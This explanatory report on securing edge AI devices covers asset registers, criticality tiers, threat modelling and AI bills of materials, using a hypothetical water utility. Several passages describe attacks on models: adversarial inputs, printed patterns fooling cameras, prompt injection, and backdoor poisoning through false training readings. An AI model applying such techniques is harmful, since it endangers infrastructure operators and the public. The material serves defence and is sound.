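# Protecting AI models, components, identities and control logic on edge devices

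## Edge AI systems and the four kinds of asset in them

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that makes inferences or decisions on or near the device that collects the data, with or without a cloud connection. Examples include a phone that transcribes speech without sending the recording anywhere and a factory sensor that predicts a breakdown. In cloud AI, the device sends its data to a distant data centre, which returns the result.

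*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how edge AI is usually built: developers train a model elsewhere, often on a large server, and compress it to fit a device with little memory and power. The device then only runs the finished model on new data, which is called inference. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the Canadian government's authority on the subject, notes that edge AI is often hybrid, with the device working locally and the cloud supplying model updates, monitoring or a fallback. Organisations choose edge AI because it responds quickly, uses less bandwidth, keeps more data on site and works without a connection. It does not guarantee privacy, since many devices ship with cloud services already switched on, and the money saved on cloud computing may be spent on hardware, energy and maintaining the fleet (all the edge devices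 that one organisation runs).

### Three devices

A shop's security camera has the usual parts of an edge AI system. The image sensor supplies pictures, and a vision model detects people in them. The operating system, the firmware (low-level code built into the hardware) and the runtime (the program that executes the model) pass the pictures from the sensor to the model. A credential lets the camera log in to the recorder or the vendor's cloud. A rule determines what happens next, such as calling the owner if a person appears in the frame after closing time.

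A car's driver-assistance system has the same parts, with more at stake. Its model processes camera frames and outputs something like "pedestrian, 90 per cent". Separate rules use that output to determine whether the car brakes, so anyone who can change the rules can stop it from braking even if the model detects every pedestrian correctly.

Heavy industry also uses edge AI. Some programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small rugged computers that control pumps and valves, now run compact models that look for anomalies or balance loads, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners. Some industrial devices come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, so a plant can acquire edge AI and a cloud link without intending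 to.

A hypothetical water utility has 400 pumping stations. At each station, a gateway, which is a small computer between the pumps and the utility's network, reads the sensors. A model on the gateway detects pump faults, and a rule file raises an alarm when the pressure reaches 150 pounds per square inch (psi). The utility's servers identify the gateway by its device certificate, a signed digital document that links the gateway's name to a cryptographic key. An update client fetches new models, rules and software from a central server over a cellular link. Nobody works at the stations, and the gateways keep running when the link drops.

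| Kind of asset | What it includes | On the utility's gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained models and their weights, the learned numbers that make a model what it is | The pump-fault model |
| Components | Hardware, firmware, libraries, runtimes, datasets and tools that the system depends on | The circuit board, the operating system, the runtime, the update client |
| Identities | Non-human identities: those of devices, services, scripts and AI agents, with their credentials | The device certificate and its secret key |
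| Control logic | Rules, thresholds, prompts, policies, configuration and agent code that decide what the system does with a model's output | The rule file with the 150 psi alarm |

### What makes an asset critical

An asset is critical if someone could cause serious harm by copying it, altering it, impersonating its rightful holder or making it unavailable. Which of these matters most depends on the asset.

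Copying is mainly a worry for models. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* treats weights as the core intellectual property of an AI system and warns that theft can lead to replicas and targeted attacks. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains how such attacks work. A thief with the weights can work out at leisure which inputs fool the model (adversarial examples), and if every device in the fleet runs the same model, those inputs work on all of them. The utility's pump-fault model may have almost no resale value, but a saboteur could still use it to learn which readings pass for a healthy pump.

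Alteration takes less skill. Changing the alarm threshold from 150 to 500 psi, an example the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses, requires no knowledge of machine learning. The Centre's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) includes a similar incident, in which intruders tampered with pressure values at a water facility and degraded the service to its community.

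An intruder with a stolen identity may not have to break anything. In December 2025 attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national response team, found that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have opened many of the farms. The investigators could not recover complete logs because the intruders had wiped the evidence. At the water utility, a thief with a gateway's secret key could use a laptop to report normal pressure from a station that is flooding.

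Attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 caused harm by making equipment unavailable to its operators. Intruders changed the network addresses and passwords of internet-facing PLCs, leaving operators unable to monitor their equipment and sometimes unable to control it. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, with effects that included lost pressure and flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) added that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

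The severity of the disruption depended partly on what the operators could fall back on, so the same controller can be critical in one town but only a nuisance in another. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* describes two examples from Minnesota. In Braham, staff isolated the faulty system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, while a water tower that usually holds two days' supply kept the taps running. Plymouth ran two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations by hand until it had dealt with the breach.

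In these Polish and American cases, the attackers targeted ordinary industrial equipment, not AI models. The cases are evidence about the places where edge AI runs and who attacks those places, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks the models. Academic research focuses more on the models, and its priorities probably differ from a water utility's. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works and found that half of the proposed defences address theft of intellectual property, compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, which no defence paper in the review addressed.

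### The Canadian guidance of July 2026

In guidelines published on 15 July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations that develop, deploy or operate edge AI to manage "AI devices, models, components, identities and control logic as critical assets". The devices contain the other four kinds of asset.

The guidelines have three pillars, which the Centre took over from a general primer, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*:

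- **Protecting against adversarial use of AI.** Organisations should watch how devices behave, so that they notice attackers who adapt or who use AI themselves.
- **Protecting AI systems.** This pillar covers the inventory of AI systems, the supply chain and its bills of materials (parts lists that software can read), non-human identities, disposal, and the hardening of models and control logic.
- **Protecting users and business processes.** Here the Centre deals with privacy, with safety mechanisms that do not depend on the AI, and with people's ability to override it.

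The second pillar covers most of the work of protecting the four assets. The third pillar matters when that protection fails, as it did in Braham.

An appendix sorts edge AI into eight categories, and one device may use several of them. They are rule-based systems; search, planning and optimisation; probabilistic reasoning, which combines uncertain readings from several sources; classic machine learning, such as decision trees; computer vision; deep learning for prediction and detection; generative AI, including small language models; and reinforcement learning and autonomy, which covers robots and drones that perceive, decide and act in a loop. The Centre lists typical weaknesses for each. False map data can make a route planner choose a dangerous route, and a slow bias in the inputs can skew a probabilistic estimate without setting off an alarm. A printed pattern in front of a lens can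 mislead a vision system without any digital break-in. A language model is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in its input text.

The first category is broad enough to include plain if/then rules with no learning in them, so the utility's rule file would count as an AI system even without the pump-fault model. CISA and ASD's ACSC concentrate on machine learning, language models and AI agents, though they acknowledge that their advice may also suit simpler automation. The Canadian approach seems better for protection, because an attacker who wants to keep an alarm from sounding will target whichever file is easiest to change.

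The Centre's guidelines are not binding. It calls them "a practical baseline", writes "should" throughout, and attaches no penalty or certificate. It expects organisations to add controls where a failure would be severe. It also gives little detail on methods. For example, it says organisations should sign their models and verify the signatures before loading them, but does not explain how to manage the keys on a device that spends a month offline. The Centre suggests starting with one real device and writing down what the device decides by itself, which inputs influence it, what happens if it fails or an attacker compromises it, and what takes over if nobody can trust it any more.

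### What changes outside the data centre

RAND lists storing model weights on secure servers, not on local devices, as a standard control. Edge AI systems cannot use this control because they put the model on the local device by design.

The most obvious consequence is that edge devices are easier to reach physically. A data centre has guards and locked cages, while a pumping station may have only a fence and a padlock. According to *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), these devices often stand in places their owners control only partly or not at all, and their firmware may go unpatched for long periods.

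Time offline is a separate problem. A cloud service can cancel a credential and enforce the change at once. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* points out that disconnected devices cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation (the cancelling of a credential or key). If the water utility stops trusting a supplier's key on Monday, a gateway that lost its link on Sunday will keep accepting files signed with that key, for example from a technician's laptop, until it receives the revocation. The gateway therefore needs its own checks and rules for when to refuse.

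An organisation may buy 400 identical gateways because they are cheaper to run, but a flaw in one is then likely to be in all of them. The FBI and EPA warned that contractors had given several water utilities similar network set-ups, which may have helped the attackers succeed at more of them. In Poland, the sabotage inside individual substations was at least partly automated, and CERT Polska found that the attack went through the devices in ascending order of network address.

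The last change is in who decides what to trust. Microsoft notes that in cloud AI, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the model weights. At the edge, the customer operates more of this and has to judge whether a device is in a fit state before giving it weights, keys or data. The customer can use attestation, a signed report from the device about its own hardware and software, as evidence.

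Customers do not always know that they have taken on such decisions. Some controllers at the Polish farms could check a digital signature on new firmware before installing it, but only if the owner switched the feature on, and nobody had. The attackers uploaded corrupted firmware that made controllers restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, although the turbines and panels kept generating. Switching on signature checks might not have stopped the attack, because CERT Polska also found a flaw that let attackers bypass them in versions before the manufacturer's fix.

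### Three attackers

Oesch and colleagues argue that calling a device "secure" means little without stating how many queries the attacker can make, how much time and equipment they have, and how many devices they have captured. For the water utility, three kinds of attacker account for most cases.

A remote intruder gets in over the network, through an exposed modem or a stolen password, and can access whatever that login allows. On a badly configured gateway, this includes the rule file, the model file and any credential that ordinary software can read, on every device with the same password. In 2021 hackers got into 150,000 live cameras made by Verkada, a company whose cameras run AI on the device. Oesch and colleagues attribute this to a lack of basic protections such as unique, complex passwords. The 2026 water attacks were no more sophisticated. The typical target was a controller wired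 straight to a cellular modem, often with a default or weak password, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. CISA warned that operators may have no record of some of these modems because a vendor or contractor installed them.

An attacker who compromises a supplier can get in through files the customer installs willingly. In 2024 a group called NullBulge planted malicious code in AI tools on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and used it to steal data and spread ransomware to the tools' users. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security cites the case in its primer. The Centre has also led joint guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, according to OODA Loop's *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning*. This attacker can reach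 all 400 gateways with a single update, but the malicious component's permissions limit what the attacker can access on each one.

Someone who has the device, such as a thief, a dismissed contractor or the buyer of a second-hand gateway, can read the storage chip and connect to the debug ports that engineers use for testing. With more skill, they can work out keys or weights by measuring the device's power use or radio emissions (a side-channel attack), or disturb the power supply so that the processor skips a check. A laboratory can open the chip and probe it. These attacks compromise only one gateway unless it contains a password or key that the others share, in which case the attacker can compromise the whole fleet.

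The three do not form a ranking from weak to strong. Oesch and colleagues point out that holding a device does not automatically give control of the best-protected part of its processor, and some attacks that disturb the hardware can be launched remotely through software. A person who stands in front of a camera with a printed pattern needs no access at all, so locking down files does not stop them.

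### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the rule file, from 150 to 160, produces a completely different hash. A gateway can recalculate the hash and compare it with the expected one. But anyone can calculate a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded hash will go unnoticed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing models and code, with hash checks "as a start".

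A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The signer calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature from it. Any gateway with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. An intruder without the private key cannot forge the signature. The gateway's own certificate is a statement, signed by the utility, that a certain public key belongs to, say, gateway 217. The gateway proves its identity by using the matching private key.

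As Microsoft stresses, a signature establishes where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It does not show that the file is safe, because a compromised supplier can put a valid signature on a malicious update.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. If a thief pulls the storage chip out of a gateway, encryption keeps the pump-fault model secret, provided the key is not stored on the same chip. Encryption does not protect the model while it is running, because the gateway normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the right process can then copy them from memory.

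## Finding and ranking the AI systems in a fleet

A utility cannot sign, update or retire a model that it does not know it has, so the first step is to list its models. Few organisations have a complete list even of their ordinary equipment. *Your security program knows about the firewall* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Honeywell survey of 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure, only 21 per cent of whom had a complete inventory of what was connected to their networks. Yet 88 per cent described their security programmes as mature, according to *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026), although Pogorelec gives this answer as "planned or design-led", which is a weaker claim. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, surveyed more than 1,600 leaders and found that 68 per cent could not see every connected asset (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network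 visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). Both companies sell security products and have a commercial interest in such findings, but their results are consistent.

These surveys counted devices, not AI systems. An inventory can list a camera's make, serial number and network address but omit the AI model inside it, so the share of organisations with a full list of their edge AI is probably below 21 per cent.

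Some evidence suggests that a good inventory helps organisations recover from an attack. Among Honeywell's respondents who had been through a significant incident, 42 per cent of those with a comprehensive or substantial inventory were running again within six hours, compared with 25 per cent of those with a weaker one. Pogorelec cautions against reading too much into that gap, because the group with weaker inventories had only 91 respondents and organisations with good inventories may do many other things well. The link is still plausible, because staff cannot isolate a device if they do not know it exists.

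### Where to look

CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, covers operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends a physical inspection and a "logical survey", which collects digital and network data about each system. It also suggests checking paperwork such as integrator agreements, vendor manuals and maintenance records. The guide does not cover AI specifically, but its methods can be applied to AI systems with a few additions.

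| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and maintenance records | Products sold as AI, subscriptions, the names of installers | Free downloads, bundled features, equipment that a contractor supplied |
| Passive network monitoring | Devices that communicate, and the cloud services they contact | Silent devices, links that bypass the monitored network, models that send nothing |
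| Scans for model files and inference libraries | Models stored as ordinary files | Models built into firmware, encrypted models, plain if/then rules |
| Supplier questionnaires | Models inside sealed products | Parts the supplier bought in and knows little about, features added later |
| Site visits | Unlisted boxes, modems and cameras | The software inside them |

In passive monitoring, a network switch sends a copy of its traffic to a recorder, without adding any traffic to the network. This can reveal a camera that contacts its vendor's cloud every night. It is a poor way to find edge AI, because a model that runs on the device may produce no traffic. It also misses a gateway that communicates through its own cellular modem, which may be one of the unrecorded modems that CISA warned about.

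File scans are better at finding the models themselves. A technician logs in to a gateway and searches for file types such as .onnx, .tflite and .gguf, or for libraries that run models, such as ONNX Runtime. If a utility's 400 gateways really do run the same software, the technician can search a spare one in the workshop and apply the result to the rest.

An active scan is riskier. The scanner sends messages to every address, tries many ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen) and identifies devices from their replies. Office computers usually handle this without trouble. An old controller may have a weak processor and network software that was tested only with expected messages, so a burst of unfamiliar ones can make it slow down or restart while it is running a pump. According to Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025*, ordinary IT discovery tools often need active scans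 that can disrupt industrial processes, and they give too little detail on controllers' configuration and firmware. Dragos sells an alternative, but the concern is common among plant engineers. A careful utility would try the scan on spare equipment first, then run it station by station during planned maintenance with someone on site.

Site visits are slow, and making 400 of them as a separate project may be impractical. But technicians already visit the stations for repairs, and they can photograph every box and cable in a few minutes while there. Supplier questionnaires take less effort than site visits and work best with concrete questions. Asking "Does any feature classify, predict or recommend?" will identify more AI systems than asking "Does this product contain AI?"

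The search also needs a wide definition of AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks organisations to look for rule-based automation and for embedded features that "may not be immediately apparent". CISA and ASD's ACSC describe roughly where AI tends to be in a plant. Some controllers run small models, larger models analyse data from the supervisory systems or forecast maintenance for a whole site, and language models mostly run on the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Cameras and building systems deserve a separate check, because only 20 per cent of Honeywell's respondents continuously monitored more than three-quarters of their cameras, thermostats and similar connected devices.

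### AI that arrives in an update

Suppose the water utility bought ordinary security cameras in 2022, and this year the vendor's firmware update adds person detection. The invoice still lists a plain camera, and the network address is the same. Staff who filled in a questionnaire in 2022 would have correctly answered that the cameras had no AI. If the feature is on by default, the utility now has a few hundred vision models it didn't choose, and the cameras may be sending new data to the vendor.

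The utility can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to announce any new AI feature before shipping it. It can also install each update on one test camera and compare the camera's files and outgoing connections before and after. A new model file or an unfamiliar cloud address is a reason to pause the rollout and ask the vendor about it. Staff can then switch the feature off or treat it as a new system, with an owner and an entry in the register.

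### The asset register

CISA names 14 high-priority fields for an OT inventory, including the asset's number, role, criticality, manufacturer, network address, location and user accounts. It gives software version and owner only medium priority, and no field covers an AI model or a rule file. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds the questions that matter for AI: what the system does, what could happen if it fails, whether it affects a physical process, and whether there is a fallback or manual control. It also asks whether the system is fully local or depends on a cloud or gateway.

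The table below combines the two for gateway 217 at the hypothetical water utility. In this example, the utility has recently added a rule that stops a pump when the model reports a severe fault.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of pumping operations |
| Location | Station 217, locked control cabinet |
| Function | Detects pump faults and high pressure |
| Physical effect | Raises alarms; stops a pump on a severe fault |
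| Connectivity | Works locally; cellular link to the update server |
| Fallback | Technician runs the pumps by hand; longest drill six hours, March 2026 |
| Model version | Pump-fault model 3.2, with its hash |
| Rule version | Rule file 14, with its hash; alarm at 150 psi |
| Credentials held | Device certificate, expires June 2027; one maintenance account |
| Tier | Safety-critical |
| Last confirmed | 1 December 2026 |

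The credentials field lists each credential and its expiry date, but never the secret itself. The register would still be useful to a thief because it shows where the equipment is and what it can do. CISA advises keeping the data in one central system with its own security controls.

Most of the row is the same for all 400 gateways. The utility can write the shared part once and keep a short record for each device with its location, certificate, installed versions and date of last contact.

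People are most likely to fill in the fallback field with what they hope would work. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey by SANS, a security training organisation. Every security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of the office network, either cut off from it or under manual control. Only 15 per cent of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 per cent did not know. The contrast is rough because the sample of chiefs was smaller and the questions were not identical, but it supports recording the date and length of the last drill instead of a bare "yes". The field should also name who can operate the fallback, since 68 per cent of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational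 risk.

A fallback that works for one station may fail for the whole fleet. If the utility has 12 technicians, it can run perhaps a dozen stations by hand. If an attacker disables all 400 gateways, nobody is left to run the other stations.

### Safety-critical, business-critical and operational systems

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sorts systems into safety-critical, business-critical and operational tiers but does not define them. A workable reading is that a system is safety-critical if its failure or misuse could injure people or deprive them of something they need to stay safe, such as clean water; business-critical if that could stop the organisation's main work or cause a serious financial loss; and operational if staff could work around the problem for a while.

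A system's tier depends on what the whole system can do and has little to do with the price of its model. Suppose the utility's engineers also carry tablets with a language model that summarises their notes. That model cost far more to develop than the pump-fault model, and a thief could perhaps sell it, but it belongs in the operational tier because the engineers can read their own notes if it fails. The pump-fault model is nearly worthless on the market, but it belongs in the top tier because its output can stop a pump, and a loss of pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes. The same model would rank much lower at a utility that used it only to suggest maintenance dates. Even a one-line change to a rule can change a system's tier.

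Ranking by type of equipment can go wrong, as in CISA's examples for the water sector, which list pumps and chemical dosing as high-criticality but the PLCs that run them as medium. CISA's oil and electricity examples put PLCs for critical processes in the high group. CISA developed the lists in working sessions with about 14 organisations and does not present them as authoritative. A utility that copied the water list would protect the PLCs less than the pumps they run, giving an attacker an easier route to the pumps. The July 2026 attacks on the water sector targeted PLCs. A safer rule is to rank a controller at least as high as the most critical equipment it can operate.

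By the same reasoning, the utility's update server is safety-critical, because it can change the rules on every gateway. Dependencies also raise the ranking of some ordinary equipment. CISA's water list puts heating and cooling in the low group, but Pogorelec points out that when a chiller stops cooling, the servers that depend on it go down.

Sorting systems into tiers also reveals designs that should not be used. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. If a language model makes the decisions in a system in the safety-critical tier, the utility should redesign that system before spending money on protecting it.

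### Starting from assets or from attacks

The tier shows how much a system matters but not how someone might attack it. Defenders work that out through threat modelling, which usually starts from a list of known attacks. One such list is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems. Defenders pick an attack and check, step by step, whether it would work on their own design. When a new attack appears, they examine the design again.

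In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel security researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid propose starting from the assets. They identify eight types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of those checks, and hyperparameters (settings people choose before training).

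For each asset, the defender considers nine capabilities an attacker could have. Four are degrees of reading: inspecting all of the asset, inspecting part of it, inferring its properties from outside, and observing only when something uses it. Another four are forms of writing: making arbitrary changes, making limited changes, influencing the asset indirectly, and adding data without being able to read the rest (contributing). The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

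The analysis then goes as follows:

1. For every known weakness in the system, the defender records which capability it would give an attacker over which asset.
2. For anything bought in, such as a ready-trained model, the defender records what an attacker might already have done to it, with reasons for trusting it or not.
3. Separately, the defender breaks each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it needs.
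4. An attack is in scope if the weaknesses and assumptions together supply everything it needs.

In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model later misjudges any input with a secret pattern. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, the attacker must at least be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the inputs once the model is in use. Suppose the water utility retrains its pump-fault model every year on readings from its gateways. Someone with one stolen gateway certificate can contribute false readings, and anyone who can reach the sensor wiring at a station can alter the inputs. Both conditions are met, so the attack is in scope. The utility could protect the certificates or check the model's output against a separate flow meter. The second measure would reduce the attack's effect but leave both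 weaknesses in place.

The main benefit is that when researchers publish a new attack, the utility can compare the attack's requirements with a map it already has. The work is also easier to divide, since a hardware engineer can report that a power glitch would briefly alter the weights without having to know which AI attacks that permits.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through a company search system and a coding assistant, neither of which runs at a site like a pumping station. They do not measure whether their method finds more threats or takes less time than starting from attacks. Their eight types also fit edge AI imperfectly. Neither the 150 psi threshold nor the gateway's certificate belongs to any of them, although their general method treats cryptographic keys as assets. A utility would have to add control logic and identities to the list.

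A defender who starts from assets will overlook threats to any asset missing from the register. Reading a list of attacks can expose the gap. For example, someone who learns about printed patterns that fool cameras may remember that the utility has cameras. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend using both approaches. For a fleet with a decent register, it makes sense to start with the assets and then use a catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS to look for omissions.

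### Four questions about one gateway

A small utility may never do a full threat model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's "1 device" exercise takes much less work, and an engineer and an operator could probably do it for gateway 217 in an afternoon.

**What decisions does the device make autonomously?** It raises an alarm at 150 psi and stops a pump when the model reports a severe fault. It also decides whether to accept a new model or rule file, which is easy to overlook because it triggers no physical action.

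**What inputs influence those decisions?** They include the rule file, the model, the update server and a technician's laptop, as well as the pressure and vibration sensors. At this station, the alarm rule and the model use the same pressure sensor, so one bad reading can cause errors in both.

**What happens if the device fails or is compromised?** Failure and compromise need separate answers. If the gateway fails, its reports stop and the control room notices. But an intruder who controls the gateway can stop the pump while still reporting normal pressure, so the control room may not find out until a customer calls.

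**What fallback exists if the AI stops working or can no longer be trusted?** A technician can drive out and run the pumps by hand. But at station 217 every reading reaches the control room through the gateway, so if the gateway sent false readings, nothing would prompt anyone to send the technician.

The Centre advises strengthening detection and integrity controls where inputs are weak, and prioritising safety mechanisms, network separation and human override where the consequences are severe and the fallback is poor. Gateway 217 has both problems. The cheapest useful purchase is probably a second pressure sensor that reports to the control room by another route. The utility should also consider an interlock, a safety mechanism that blocks dangerous actions independently of the AI. Neither measure involves the model. This is often the case in exercises of this kind, which is a good reason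 to do one before buying AI security products.

### How registers go stale

A register is accurate when it is finished but goes out of date as equipment, settings and staff change. A technician may replace a failed gateway with a spare that runs an older model. An engineer may raise an alarm threshold during a storm and forget to lower it. The named owner may leave. A scrapped gateway may stay on the list, and its certificate may still work.

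Change control is meant to prevent this by requiring a request, an approval and a record for every change to a system, and by making the register update part of finishing the job. CISA wants organisations to update the inventory whenever a device enters or leaves the system, "even under emergency change authority". It is right to be strict here, because people skip the paperwork in emergencies. The technician can fit the spare first and update the entry the next morning, provided the job stays open until then. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also wants new AI capabilities to trigger a review, which would catch the camera update and the rule that allowed the pump-fault model to stop pumps.

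People are more likely to follow a procedure when skipping it is inconvenient. The utility could refuse to issue a certificate to any gateway without an entry in the register, so that an unlisted gateway cannot connect to its servers. Each gateway could also send the hashes of its model and rule file whenever it checks in. If a hash differed from the one in the register and no approved change explained it, the server would alert the owner.

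Some gateways spend weeks offline, so the register needs both the version that should be installed and the version last confirmed, with the date of confirmation. An intruder who controls a gateway can make it report the expected hashes, so the automatic comparison will catch technicians' oversights more reliably than attacks. The utility therefore still has to send people to check a sample of the stations.

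## Listing models and components in a bill of materials

The utility's asset register shows that gateway 217 runs version 3.2 of the pump-fault model. The utility also needs a bill of materials, which records where the model came from and which libraries and firmware the gateway needs to run it. If a researcher finds a flaw in one of those libraries, the utility can use the bill of materials to work out whether its 400 gateways have the flaw.

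### What an ordinary software list leaves out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software in a product. It should also cover the smaller pieces inside each component, such as those within a library that handles encrypted connections. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) was published on 29 July with 17 partner agencies and replaces an American list from 2021. It has 17 data fields. Eight describe a component: its name, version, producer, licence, dependencies, hash, the algorithm used to compute the hash, and identifiers that let software look the component up in a database of known flaws. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, with which tool and when.

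CISA wants the list to be complete enough that, if a newly reported flaw is in a component that isn't listed, the customer can conclude that the product is unaffected. Authors who leave a field empty should state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it, because a buyer can press the supplier only for an answer the supplier has.

These rules suit programs better than models. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, and a model's weights are numbers. A supplier could arguably list the runtime on gateway 217, omit the pump-fault model that the runtime loads, and still meet the minimum. The training data is even less likely to appear, because it never ships with the product. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need extra fields, but it adds none and refers readers to a list the G7 countries published two months earlier.

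### The G7 list

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group agreed on a list of "minimum elements" for an AIBOM, with 50 fields in seven clusters. French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's page about the list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describes an AIBOM as a map of the AI supply chain and of the components in a system.

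| Cluster | Fields | What it covers | Example from the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself: author, version, tool, date, signature | The utility's engineers updated it on 1 December 2026 |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system: parts, data flows, inputs and outputs, intended use | Sensor readings pass through the gateway to the control room |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, training and lineage | Pump-fault model 3.2 |
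| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, hash, sensitivity and licence | Past pressure and vibration readings |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list | The runtime and the gateway's firmware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, where to find known flaws | Encrypted storage |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Share of the time the gateway is working |

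The working group states that the elements on the list are not mandatory and create no new requirements, although some laws may require the same information. The elements add to the general ones for SBOMs, so a full AIBOM also contains an ordinary SBOM. The two sets overlap considerably, and all ten fields in the Metadata cluster have a counterpart in CISA's July document.

The group considered but left out a field for autonomy, meaning how much the system decides by itself. It agreed that the field could help people judge how much damage a compromised system might do, but noted that countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. This leaves a gap for edge AI, because two gateways could have identical AIBOMs even if one stops pumps and the other only suggests maintenance dates. The utility's register records this difference under "physical effect", so the utility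 should keep the register and the AIBOMs linked.

Control logic has no field of its own either. The utility could list its rule file under "system components", which covers models, databases and other software. CISA lets authors include configuration files that affect security, and the utility should do so.

Reactions to the G7 list were friendly but mixed. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats estimated that it covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed, but found it weak on what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worried that organisations might find it hard to put into practice. Both men have built AIBOM generators, so they have an interest in AIBOMs being adopted.

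Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, object that a list of optional fields cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some fields too open-ended. For example, two suppliers could fill in "security controls" so differently that software could not compare the answers. As a starting point for discussion, they offer 21 fields about models and datasets, on top of a full SBOM. Friedman ran much of the US government's work on SBOMs, where the original minimum was short and fairly strict, and he and Leiserson favour the same approach here. For a utility with few staff, a short list filled in consistently would probably be more useful than a long one open to interpretation.

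### The fields that matter most on a gateway

The model hash lets a technician confirm that the file on a gateway matches the one on the list, provided the supplier hashed the right file. Developers often compress edge models by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Tzoumas (2026) points out in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, a white paper from the company Latent AI, that the resulting file differs from the one reviewers inspected. If a supplier lists the hash of the full-size model, it won't match the compressed file on the gateway. The utility needs the hash of the compressed file and a record of the full-size model it was made from.

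That record is part of the model's lineage, the earlier models that developers compressed, trained further or combined to make this one. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, the utility can use the lineage to look for models derived from it. The G7 list puts lineage in a general "model description" field, together with the model's capabilities and limitations. People can read that field easily, but it will be hard to search with software across many suppliers unless they all write it the same way.

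The runtime and the firmware belong in the "infrastructure software" field. These may be the most useful entries in the AIBOM for the utility, because thousands of organisations may use the same runtime, so researchers look for flaws in it and publish what they find, while nobody outside the utility is likely to study the pump-fault model.

For hardware, the G7 list has only a link to a separate hardware bill of materials (HBOM), if one exists. That is not much detail for edge AI. Suppose the manufacturer switched to a different chip halfway through the utility's order of 400 gateways. The software list would be the same for all of them, but a flaw in the new chip would affect only the gateways that contain it. To find those, the utility would need a hardware list for each production batch and the serial numbers in its register.

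### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 elements describe what an AIBOM should contain but don't specify a file format. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both can describe AI models.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 an international standard. The format covers software, hardware, services and machine learning models, so one file can list a gateway's circuit board, firmware, model and configuration. The CycloneDX project is developing version 2.0, which it plans to extend to threat models and risk ratings.

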